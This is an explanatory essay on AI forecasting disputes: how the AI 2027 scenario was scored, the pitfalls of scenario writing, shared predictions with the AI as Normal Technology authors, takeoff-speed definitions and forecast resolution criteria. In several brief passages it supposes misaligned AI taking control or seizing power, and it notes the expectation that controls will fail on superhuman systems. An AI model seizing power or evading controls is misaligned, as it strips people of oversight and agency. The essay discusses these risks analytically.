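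A single score also combines measures of different things. SWE-bench Verified measures capability, while revenue is more a measure of adoption. In 2025, revenue grew slightly faster than in the story, but SWE-bench Verified scores improved much more slowly. Someone who heard only that progress was at 65% might assume that both were lagging.

By August, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70–90%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The authors also acknowledged some misses. In the story, the Chinese government has brought the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but they had seen no sign of that. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, although they suspected they had chosen a poor survey question to measure it.

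The most disputed score was for "uplift", the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and reported that uplift was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. In the comments, Kokotajlo and Lifland said this was misleading. When they wrote the story, they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. According to Kokotajlo, uplift had since risen about as steeply as they expected, but from a lower starting point.

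An invented example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose that in the story AI speeds up research by 30% at first and by 50% a year later, while the real figures are 10% and 30%. The speedup rises by 20 percentage points in both cases. But after a year the real world has only reached the story's starting point, so its score would be zero.

Even the authors described the 17% differently. Kokotajlo warned readers not to conclude that progress was only 17% as fast as expected, while Lifland wrote that it was 17% slower than expected, which would make it 83% of the expected pace. Lifland also stressed that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the figure was an educated guess.

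Nine months later, the same part of the forecast looked too cautious. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the story. This estimate is also uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. The new calculation also measured the overall pace of AI progress, whereas the February score measured software research.

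The good scores *AI 2027* has received so far are weak evidence about the most dramatic part of its story. A commenter on Second Thoughts described it as two stories, one in which AI improves fairly steadily until early 2027 and one in which it suddenly takes over most office work. The first can come true without the second. The blog post argued that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who don't make similar predictions about the period before AI gets close to a strong form of AGI. Lifland thought there would be useful evidence before then, but agreed that it might not be obvious. Tadepalli doubts that faster AI research will carry over to other fields, and the evidence so far doesn't settle that either.

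### Why a detailed story is unlikely to come true

According to the conjunction rule, a combination of events can't be more likely than any one of them. If the events are independent, the chance that all of them happen is the product of their separate chances, so ten steps that each have an 80% chance have a combined chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader could therefore find every step of a story convincing even though the whole story would probably not come true.

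Kokotajlo accepted this in the interview with jasmi.news: "The probability of literally this scenario happening is extremely small." He and his co-authors hoped only that real events would broadly resemble the story.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make an outcome look too unlikely. The steps in a story often depend on one another. For example, AI that automates programming makes faster AI research more likely. If the first of ten steps has an 80% chance, and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the combined chance is 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50%. The same outcome can also come about in other ways. OpenBrain might build superintelligence even if China never stole its model, so superintelligence by the end of 2027 is more likely than this particular story.

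A story that takes the most likely event at every step may not be realistic either. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would describe two years without an extraordinary event, even though the chance of at least one in that time is about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). Lifland thought *AI 2027* should probably have included more surprises, though this would have given critics more improbable details to attack.

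People don't naturally follow the conjunction rule. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations would both happen. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its outcome required an additional event. The invasion supplied a cause for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

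The experiment suggests that a vivid story could make readers too confident in its ending, even if the authors state their uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* warns that writers may also overestimate the likelihood of a scenario they describe in great detail, because they can picture it more easily than the futures they haven't written about.

### The dispute over scenario writing

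In an online exchange with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Matthew Barnett, who researches the future of AI, expressed doubts about writing detailed scenarios. Barnett sees the future as a range of possibilities that becomes harder to map the further ahead one looks, so a detailed scenario could give others the false impression that Barnett was confident in one course of events.

Greenblatt replied that writing a scenario doesn't require such confidence. People often think better about a specific story, and in writing one they may notice that they have overlooked something important or assumed something implausible. Greenblatt doubted that power could pass very quickly from people to AI unless the AI seized it. If Barnett described how a quick and peaceful transfer might happen, Greenblatt could identify the step that seemed wrong. But Greenblatt did not expect scenarios to settle their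 technical disagreements, such as whether AI could improve explosively without more computer hardware.

Greenblatt's approach works best if both sides write scenarios, and few people have done so. The *AI 2027* team held a contest for alternative scenarios and received about 15 entries, most of them poor, according to Kokotajlo. Lifland was disappointed that so little good work had built on the story, though critics found real errors in the forecasting model published alongside it. The team also wrote an essay with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect much slower change.

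Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang criticised *AI 2027* in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, found the story hard to evaluate because she couldn't easily tell which claims the authors stood behind and what research supported each one. She also objected to focusing readers on one path when the authors admitted enormous uncertainty. In her view, the smooth narrative made the future seem like something that happens to people and gave them few ideas about how to change it.

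The authors were more confident in some of the story's details than in others, which supports Huang's first complaint. They stated some of their uncertainty in footnotes and supplements, where readers had to look for it. Huang's point about human choice is also fair, although the story does include a decision that leads either to disaster or to survival. Kokotajlo told her that the group would publish recommendations later, and that these would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. In 2026 the group released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about what governments should do.

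Dai predicted that if an event didn't happen on time, the authors would say the general trend still held. Their scoring method does work somewhat like this, because it treats a missed date as slower progress rather than a failed prediction. However, they published the misses along with the successes, and a very low score would have embarrassed them. A vague prediction of rapid progress would have given critics much less to check.

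The authors defend the story format partly on the grounds that writing a story forces them to think about consequences. One of their war games led to the idea that advanced AI might design reliable lie detectors. Governments could use these to check whether another country was keeping to a treaty, but a president could also use them to test officials' loyalty. Kokotajlo said the team had not considered this before the game. Writing scenarios may help the writers in this way without helping their readers.

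The AI Futures Project also proposes "scenario scrutiny", in which people who recommend a policy write a plausible story where it makes the world better. This method looks for weaknesses in one plan, whereas scenario planning compares plans across several futures. A story about retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, for example, would have to explain which jobs they move into, how many of those jobs there are, and how long it takes before AI can do those too. The project found a gap in one of its own plans this way. The plan called for the United States and China to agree to a pause, but much of the technology needed to verify such an agreement did not yet exist. The project therefore added an urgent programme, earlier in the story, to develop that technology.

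The AI Futures Project concedes that scenarios take longer to read than a list of principles, and that writers can become more confident without resolving their confusion. Saying that something happens "with 38% probability" is also awkward in the middle of a narrative. The group recommends putting such probabilities in notes and supplements, and writing several scenarios so that a policy does not depend on any one of them being right. The press coverage of *AI 2027* suggests that notes are not enough when the title contains a year, because many people will remember the year and never read the notes.

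## Public disputes: where fixing the terms narrowed the gap

Some of the best-known opponents in the debate about AI have tried to work out in public how much they really disagree. The *AI 2027* team wrote an essay with two researchers who expect AI to change the world gradually. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil have compared forecasts twice, three years apart. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for years about takeoff, and Christiano gave the word a numerical definition.

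Because these are case reports rather than experiments, nobody knows how close the same people would have come to agreement if they had kept arguing without agreeing on terms. The participants also chose to cooperate, which more hostile opponents might refuse to do. The cases can still help identify which disagreements were misunderstandings and which were real.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

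*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both came out in April 2025, and readers soon treated them as opposites. That June, Kokotajlo debated Arvind Narayanan on the Bankless podcast (*AI DEBATE*, 2025), under the title "Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?" The word "normal" made the contrast look sharper than it was, because it suggests that AI won't matter much. But *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan wrote with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

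In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. They looked for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on what was probably the same workshop, notes that some observers see AI companies' use of AI in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

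The participants were trying to find disagreements, so their failure to find them is better evidence of shared views than agreement at a meeting meant to produce it. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland revised until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in November 2025.

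The writers said the term "strong AGI" had caused substantial confusion, so they chose a shared meaning for it, "humans in the cloud". By this they meant AI systems that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best people. Such systems could do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

Both sides then agreed on two conditional forecasts. The first is that before strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. When it takes over a task, people will usually move to another, and firms will hand over work slowly as they come to trust it. The second is that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the results will not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* team added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

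The second agreement follows largely from the definition. People can usually keep working when a machine takes over one of their tasks because they are better than the machine at something else. Strong AGI by definition learns new tasks at least as well as people and does them more cheaply, so it would take over the other tasks too. The words "and deploys" also rule out disagreement about adoption. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists and AI experts expected different growth from the same rapid scenario, which did not specify how widely firms would use the AI.

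### The shared predictions a year later

The joint essay also includes several predictions for the years to 2029.

| Shared prediction | How firmly the writers stated it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, AI will outscore the best people on the leading benchmarks of 2025 | "Possible" | On course |
| Before strong AGI, AI will speed up AI research, but not dramatically | Expected | Anthropic's progress may have doubled in speed |
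| Strong AGI will not arrive before 2029 | Probable | Two of the writers now see a large chance that it will |
| In early 2029, AI will be unable to discover new science independently | Probable | Hard to defend for mathematics |
| At the end of 2029, AI will still be unable to book a flight reliably | Would not be very surprising | Not yet due |

The prediction about science has been the least accurate. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

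The prediction was part of a description of a world that would look much as it did in 2025, and few readers would have taken that to allow for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone could still defend the prediction by saying that Claude did not work "independently", because Alpöge took part, or that mathematics is not a science. The writers defined neither word, although they had defined "strong AGI" with care.

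The prediction has held up better in fields where nobody can check the results automatically. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a test in which leading AI agents attempted open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers.

The agreement about the date of strong AGI was weaker than it sounded, because "probably not before 2029" fits any probability below 50%. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave a similar milestone about a 28% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, so their figure was presumably much lower. The writers acknowledged that the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely", with medians of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

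By November 2026 even that agreement was in doubt, because Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 35–65% for arrival before 2028, a year earlier than the date in the joint essay. The two forecasts have slightly different milestones and conditions, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The change came from new evidence, which had a large effect on people who already thought early arrival fairly likely. The shared definition was still as clear as before.

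In its report on Anthropic's faster progress, METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The prediction that research would not accelerate "dramatically" had no threshold, so whether this contradicts it is a matter of opinion.

GPT-6 Astra has already come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, though only with software that preserves its reasoning. The writers had said only that AI might beat the best people on this test by 2027 or 2028, a prediction that could hardly turn out wrong. The prediction about booking flights has the same problem, because if AI books them perfectly in 2029, the writers can say they never ruled it out. They had fixed the events and the dates, but by using words such as "possible" and "probably", they could agree without comparing their probabilities.

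### What the definition could not settle

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by training ever larger language models. They regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. To become that capable, a system would have to learn from its work in the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. They give the example of self-driving cars. Better cars could drive in more conditions, which produced the data to improve them further, but developers had to expand testing cautiously, and the process took more than two decades.

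The *AI 2027* team had already answered this argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the original essay. The team argued that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the world does not force learning to drive to take decades. In the team's view, self-driving cars took so long because AI needs far more data than people do, and future systems may need less.

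If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, forecasters can't fully separate capability from adoption. A system that becomes capable only through use will arrive later if firms are slow to adopt its predecessors. Forecasters could still date capability and adoption separately, but they would have to explain how the capability date depends on adoption of earlier systems.

The two sides also disagree about how much benchmarks reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure the ability they are supposed to measure. A model could be superhuman at the programming problems in SWE-bench and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The *AI 2027* team accepts that there is a gap between test scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller. The team considers some tests of AI research and programming important evidence of how soon AI will automate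 its own development.

Since then, the *AI 2027* team has made more use of evidence from real work. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in the team's method of forecasting from METR's task lengths. Nobody knew what task length an AI would need to count as an automated coder. The team therefore added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and one based on revenue. This responds to part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint, but the team's dates became slightly earlier.

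The biggest dispute is about what happens once AI automates AI research. *AI 2027* forecasts rapid self-improvement, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to limit it. They have said that they are more likely to be wrong about AI as a whole if AI begins to improve itself in this way, so both sides have an event to watch for.

Part of this dispute was a misunderstanding about the word "gradual". Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted a "gradual increase" in the automation of AI research, not a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project replied that its own forecasts contained no sudden jump, and compared them to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is still too steep to ski down. Narayanan and Kapoor had used "gradual" to suggest a modest pace, while the AI Futures Project took it to mean only that there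 would be no jump. They still disagree about the pace once the two meanings are separated.

They had also measured adoption differently. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project cited a different study, in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. It argued that hours are a poor measure of importance, giving the example of Amazon, which people use for only a few minutes a week, and that the most aggressive adopters matter more than the average. In its scenario, these are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. Both sides could accept all the figures and still disagree about whether adoption has been fast.

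### Fast progress and slower effects

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation, STABL. They chart views in the AI debate on two axes, which show how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously people take the obstacles between a capability and its effects.

"Technological determinists" rank high on the first axis and low on the second. They expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. People who rank low on the first axis and high on the second see the obstacles clearly but want technology to fit existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues rank high on both. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine when society changes.

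Kapoor and colleagues give an example from medicine. A determinist might claim that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and a critic might answer that clinical trials take years however fast AI discovers drugs. They accept the critic's point but ask how to make trials faster, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations. A forecast of slow medical progress therefore depends partly on whether regulators change their rules.

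This position means Narayanan and Kapoor can't be described simply as people who expect slow AI progress. It also brings them closer to the *AI 2027* team on what to study. They had previously said they did not discuss AI's self-improvement much, but measuring progress towards it is now first on their research agenda. They want to test it with long, open-ended projects, because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such work and on tasks with checkable answers.

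*AI 2027* would reply that a superintelligent AI could help remove the obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. Both sides would then have to estimate how quickly an institution can change with help from something far more capable than its staff, and no past technology provides a close comparison.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil in 2023 and 2026

In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra spent three hours on a written dialogue about when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. *AI Timelines*, published by Habryka, gives their medians as 4 years for Kokotajlo (2027), 13 for Cotra (2036) and 40 for Erdil (2063).

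The shared milestone made it clear that the three disagreed about AI and not just about words, and it helped them find out why. Kokotajlo and Cotra both started by asking how much computing power it would take to train such an AI and when companies would have it. Kokotajlo's central estimate of the computing power was a few factors of ten lower than Cotra's. He also thought AI would probably reach the milestone while companies could still increase their computing power quickly by spending more on existing chips. Cotra thought it was more likely to take longer, in which case progress would depend on building up the chip industry.

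Cotra added that AI products had developed more slowly than she had expected, and that those of 2023 were about as good as she had imagined for 2021. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made a similar mistake, but thought it moved his dates by only a few years. He said they seemed to agree "qualitatively but disagree quantitatively", and Cotra said this was basically right.

Erdil disagreed for a different reason, giving only a 50% chance that the sort of model the others used captured most of what mattered. If it did, Erdil would roughly agree with Cotra's 13 years, but if not, Erdil saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

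An example with partly invented figures shows how this could produce a median of 40 years. Suppose the chance of reaching the milestone within 40 years is 85% if the model is right and 15% if it is wrong. The overall chance is then

(0.5 × 85%) + (0.5 × 15%) = 50%.

Cotra and Erdil, whose forecasts were 13 years and 40 years, disagreed mainly about how far to trust a model. A reader who saw only those two figures might think they disagreed about how fast computing power would grow.

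The forecasts were for the same milestone but assumed different conditions. Habryka asked whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Kokotajlo had assumed that such action would delay AI by no more than a year, Cotra had included regulation and caution among many possible sources of delay, and Erdil had made a general allowance for overlooked factors. Different assumptions about politics may therefore explain part of the gap between their dates.

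By November 2026 Erdil worked at Google DeepMind and had a median of 2040 for "full automation". The introduction to Patel's debate does not define this term. If it includes physical work, it is a harder milestone than automating remote jobs, yet Erdil's date for it was 23 years earlier than the one he gave for remote jobs in 2023. Between the two forecasts, one section of Patel's interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". By November 2026 Kokotajlo had moved to later dates and then returned to expecting the decisive event in 2027.

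The gap between the two men's central dates had therefore shrunk from 36 years to about 13, although the milestones differed. Erdil's forecast had moved, and the obvious reason is three years of rapid progress in AI. Better wording cannot explain most of the narrowing, because the two men had already agreed on a precise milestone in 2023.

The debate cleared up some misunderstandings. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thought AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo clarified that he thought misaligned AI would probably be in control within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially, but he did not think everyone would probably be dead by then.

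Patel's written summary also changed Erdil's forecast slightly. In the debate, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years, in which AI uses a fixed supply of computing power so much better that it might achieve ten years of progress in six months. The summary gives "around 20%" for an intelligence explosion before 2029. That is the top of Erdil's range, applied to a period almost a year shorter, and "intelligence explosion" could also include one that needed more chips. The difference is small compared with Kokotajlo's figure of over 50%, but it shows that a summary can alter even a carefully stated forecast.

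Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on the need for a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty on superintelligence. But they disagreed about whether to pause AI development. Erdil thought it was too early, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues had written that month that it would be "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow down if AI was going to automate AI research in 2027. They also disagreed about how well future AI would treat people and how much comfort to take from current AI mostly seeming nice, a disagreement that no definition of an intelligence explosion could settle.

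In 2023 all three participants said that better transfer of skills, such as an AI trained on one type of video game quickly learning another, would lead them to expect AI much sooner. Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, by the end of 2027. This test is slightly different, because an AI might beat a game only after long practice. But if Erdil is right, one of the group's main cruxes may soon be close to settled, and Erdil's median would still be more than a decade away.

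### What "slow takeoff" meant

An older dispute, between Christiano and Yudkowsky, is about how suddenly AI's effects will grow. Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, expected AI to have fairly modest effects until some system suddenly became powerful enough to transform the world. Christiano expected a "slow takeoff", which his *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defined in terms of world economic output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

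This sense of "slow" has little to do with the everyday one, as the growth rates show. If output doubles in *n* years, its average annual growth is 2^(1/n) − 1.

| Time for world output to double | Average annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3%, roughly the recent rate |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Even in the slow version, the world economy grows at about six times the recent rate for four years, which is faster than anyone alive has seen, and then grows faster still. A reader who took "slow" to mean gentle would have expected far less disruption than Christiano did.

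The definition of a slow takeoff includes no date, so readers who took "slow" to mean late were also mistaken. A slow takeoff could begin next year and a fast one in 2100. Christiano pointed out that if both sides expect superintelligence in the same year, the side that expects a slow takeoff expects large economic effects sooner, because those effects have to begin years before superintelligence arrives. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about the world before superintelligence, not about how powerful it would be.

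Christiano argued that many companies would be competing to build valuable AI, so before anyone built a system that could transform the economy, someone would probably build a slightly worse one that was already worth a great deal. Yudkowsky thought that some abilities appear only when the last necessary part is present, and pointed to human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees', but humans took over the planet. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas companies would be trying to make AI useful at every stage.

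The definition made these positions easier to compare but didn't bring the two men much closer. In a long public exchange in 2021, they struggled to find near-term events where their forecasts differed enough to bet on. Participants in the CSET workshop had the same difficulty four years later. Precise questions about the next few years can miss people's main disagreement.

Defining takeoff speed by economic output also has drawbacks. Suppose AI improves steadily for ten years, but regulation and cautious managers keep it out of most firms. If output then doubles in one year, the takeoff counts as fast even though the technology never made a sudden leap. The definition depends on when an impact occurs, so it combines the speed of AI progress with the speed of adoption. If an AI seized power before the economy had grown much, the takeoff would count as neither fast nor slow.

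Christiano's recent views show why it is a mistake to equate "slow" takeoff with "late" takeoff. In a November 2026 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano*, the best-known advocate of slow takeoff gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year. A four-year doubling of world output that ended by November 2027 would have had to begin by November 2023, and the economy has grown far more slowly since then than the 19% a year this would require. If superintelligence arrived and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own definition.

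### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on dates

In the joint essay in Asterisk, both sides also say that governments should hire people who understand AI, companies should report on their safety measures, and independent auditors should test the companies' systems. They would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current systems from controlling critical infrastructure. They agree that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, whether or not it leads to superintelligence.

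None of these policies requires agreement about when strong AGI will arrive, but the writers disagree about how much some of the policies would achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ways of controlling AI to help even if developers can't fully align it with human values. The *AI 2027* team agrees for weaker systems, but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A government could adopt all of these policies now and still face this dispute when deciding whether the controls were good enough for a stronger model.

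In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (RAND, March 2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues look for agreement on what a good outcome would require. They propose that humanity can benefit from AI only if people and AI can coexist in a way that leaves people with "meaningful agency", and if competing powers have a security system stable enough to make this possible. A commentary from Fudan University describes the underlying aim as preserving humanity's ability to direct its own future.

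Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both accept these aims but might still disagree about what would meet them. One person may think people keep meaningful agency as long as they can switch an AI off, while another may think they lose it once AI makes most economic decisions. The policies in the joint essay are narrower, so it is easier to tell whether a government has carried them out.

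A plan can also allow for disagreement about dates. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while Lifland and colleagues put it above 50%. He argues that a plan should work whether the crucial events come by the end of 2027 or later. Anyone who accepts this can plan without settling whose estimate is right.

A policy argument is easier to assess when its claims are separated. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP divided their letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow it down is a good response. The first is a forecast about a capability, the second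 is about its impact, and the third is about policy. A person who doubts the first claim might still accept the third, because governments would need time to build the option and would not have to use it.

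## Forecasts that came due: questions, bets and scorecards

A prediction that AI will "possibly" do something by 2028 can't fail, so nobody can score some of the predictions that the *AI 2027* team shared with its critics. Forecasters who want to know whether they were right need resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question. Good criteria take a lot of work to write, and even then people may settle a different question from the one they wanted answered.

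### Turning a claim into a question

"AI will soon replace office clerks" is too vague to check. To turn it into a question people can settle, a forecaster has to name an event, a date and a source of information, and add rules for unclear cases. For example, the question might be whether the number of clerical jobs in the United States will fall by at least a quarter between December 2028 and December 2032, according to the federal government's employment statistics. The rules would cover what happens if statisticians later revise the figures or move many clerks into a new job category.

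Forecasters can test a question by imagining a clairvoyant who sees the whole future but can't read minds. If the clairvoyant would have to ask what the questioner meant, the wording needs more work. "Will there be a slow takeoff?" clearly fails this test, while Christiano's version, about how fast world output doubles, does much better. Other questions have ambiguities that are easy to miss. Suppose someone had asked whether a government would nationalise an AI laboratory by 2024, and the United States had then taken over General Motors in a financial crisis. General Motors had a division that researched self-driving cars, so the clairvoyant would need to know whether the takeover counted.

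Writing good criteria for a single question can take many hours, so in 2019 a group of forecasters started an open-source dictionary of AI terms that others could reuse. It counts a job as automatable once a machine does it better than an employee of median skill, "with 6 months of training or less", at up to 10,000 times that employee's cost. The dictionary classed lift operators as automatable in 2019, but not ambulance drivers or epidemiologists.

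The cost limit is extremely high. A machine that replaced a clerk on $50,000 a year could cost $500 million a year and still meet the definition, although no firm would buy it. A forecast using this definition therefore estimates when a capability will exist, which may be years before adopting it makes sense. LEAP's definition of AGI allows only five times the human cost, and high-level machine intelligence has to be cheaper than people.

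The training limit is ambiguous, because the six months could apply to the employee or to the machine. If it applies to the employee, the bar for epidemiologists is much lower, because one with six months of training is a beginner. On the second reading, developers get six months to prepare the machine for the work. The clairvoyant would have to ask which reading the writers meant. The dictionary numbers its versions, so forecasters can record which wording they answered even if somebody later corrects it.

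### Metaculus's two questions about AGI

Two of the best-known AI questions are on Metaculus, an online forecasting site. One is about the first "weakly general" AI system, and the other is about the first general one and has harder tests. Both include a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could pass the tests | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
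| Turing test | Good enough to win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | Two hours, with text, images and sound, and judges who try to expose the machine |
| Other tests | 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns; a good score in school-leavers' mathematics; exploring every room of an old video game after less than 100 hours of play | Robotics, such as assembling a model car; expertise in several fields; difficult reasoning tests |
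| Median date, by October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Range shown with the median | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Status | Open | Open |

Both questions require a single system to pass all the tests, and someone to test it and announce the result publicly. Neither question concerns adoption or impact, so a system could pass even if no firm used it, and a collection of specialised programs could transform the economy without passing.

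The Decoder reported that the median for the stricter question once moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. The median for the weaker question has recently moved less. Anthony (2020) set that question's criteria in January 2020, in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In October 2025 the median was 17 October 2027, so a year of very fast progress brought it forward by only about six weeks.

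This is probably because the date now depends less on what AI can do than on whether anyone runs the tests. AI that solves famous open problems should manage school mathematics, but somebody has to organise a Turing test and find judges for it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this was the hardest of the four criteria because it was the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. Metaculus's administrators had to use transcripts of past contests to work out what the standard required. A modern chatbot might also fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, such as being trained to admit that it is an AI.

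Some people think the stricter Metaculus question is too easy, because a rigid model that can't develop new abilities for itself might still meet its detailed criteria. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, bettors on *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that it was at 76%, though only a few people had bet. The Manifold question addresses the concern more directly, but it relies on one person's opinion, since the person who posted it will settle it by deciding whether the winning system feels like AGI.

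Forecasts that use the same criteria aren't always comparable either. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the stricter Metaculus question word for word and has shown an expected date in 2036. But that date is a mean and Metaculus reports a median, so the two aren't comparable.

Vague criteria cause trouble even before a question comes due. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* defines AGI as a system that can understand, learn and apply its intelligence to many kinds of problem, "much like a human being". More than 300 people had bet on it, and a moderator had to add a note to the criteria in November 2025. The market was at 3%, but someone who had bet "yes" could now cite Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, in support.

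### Scoring 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd scored predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, the heads of AI companies and the public, along with Todd's own, against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

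| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
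| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast, from the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024, was wrong by almost three decades. Less than two years after the survey, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which has a million-dollar prize. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. That one miss proves little, because about one in 14 events given a 7% chance should happen, but Todd found that almost nobody had expected the progress in mathematics.

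Todd's five formal forecasts, made as a member of the LEAP panel, were easy to score because each had a measure, a date and a range. Three outcomes were within the range or on course to be, and the other two forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd blames two mistakes. The first was assuming that progress would fall halfway between the long-run trend and the faster trend that began in 2024, but the faster trend continued. The second was treating gains as additive. On a steady logarithmic trend, a test score that rises from 2% to 4% in one period will rise from 10% to 20% in a later one, not from 10% to 12%.

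Other verdicts needed interpretation. In March 2025 Todd wrote that the next leap after 2026 "might take us into beyond-human-level problem solving". Todd now thinks AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics, but a critic could reply that the sentence covered all problem-solving, or that "might" ruled nothing out. Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18, but applying it also takes interpretation, because someone has to decide what they predicted and when it happened.

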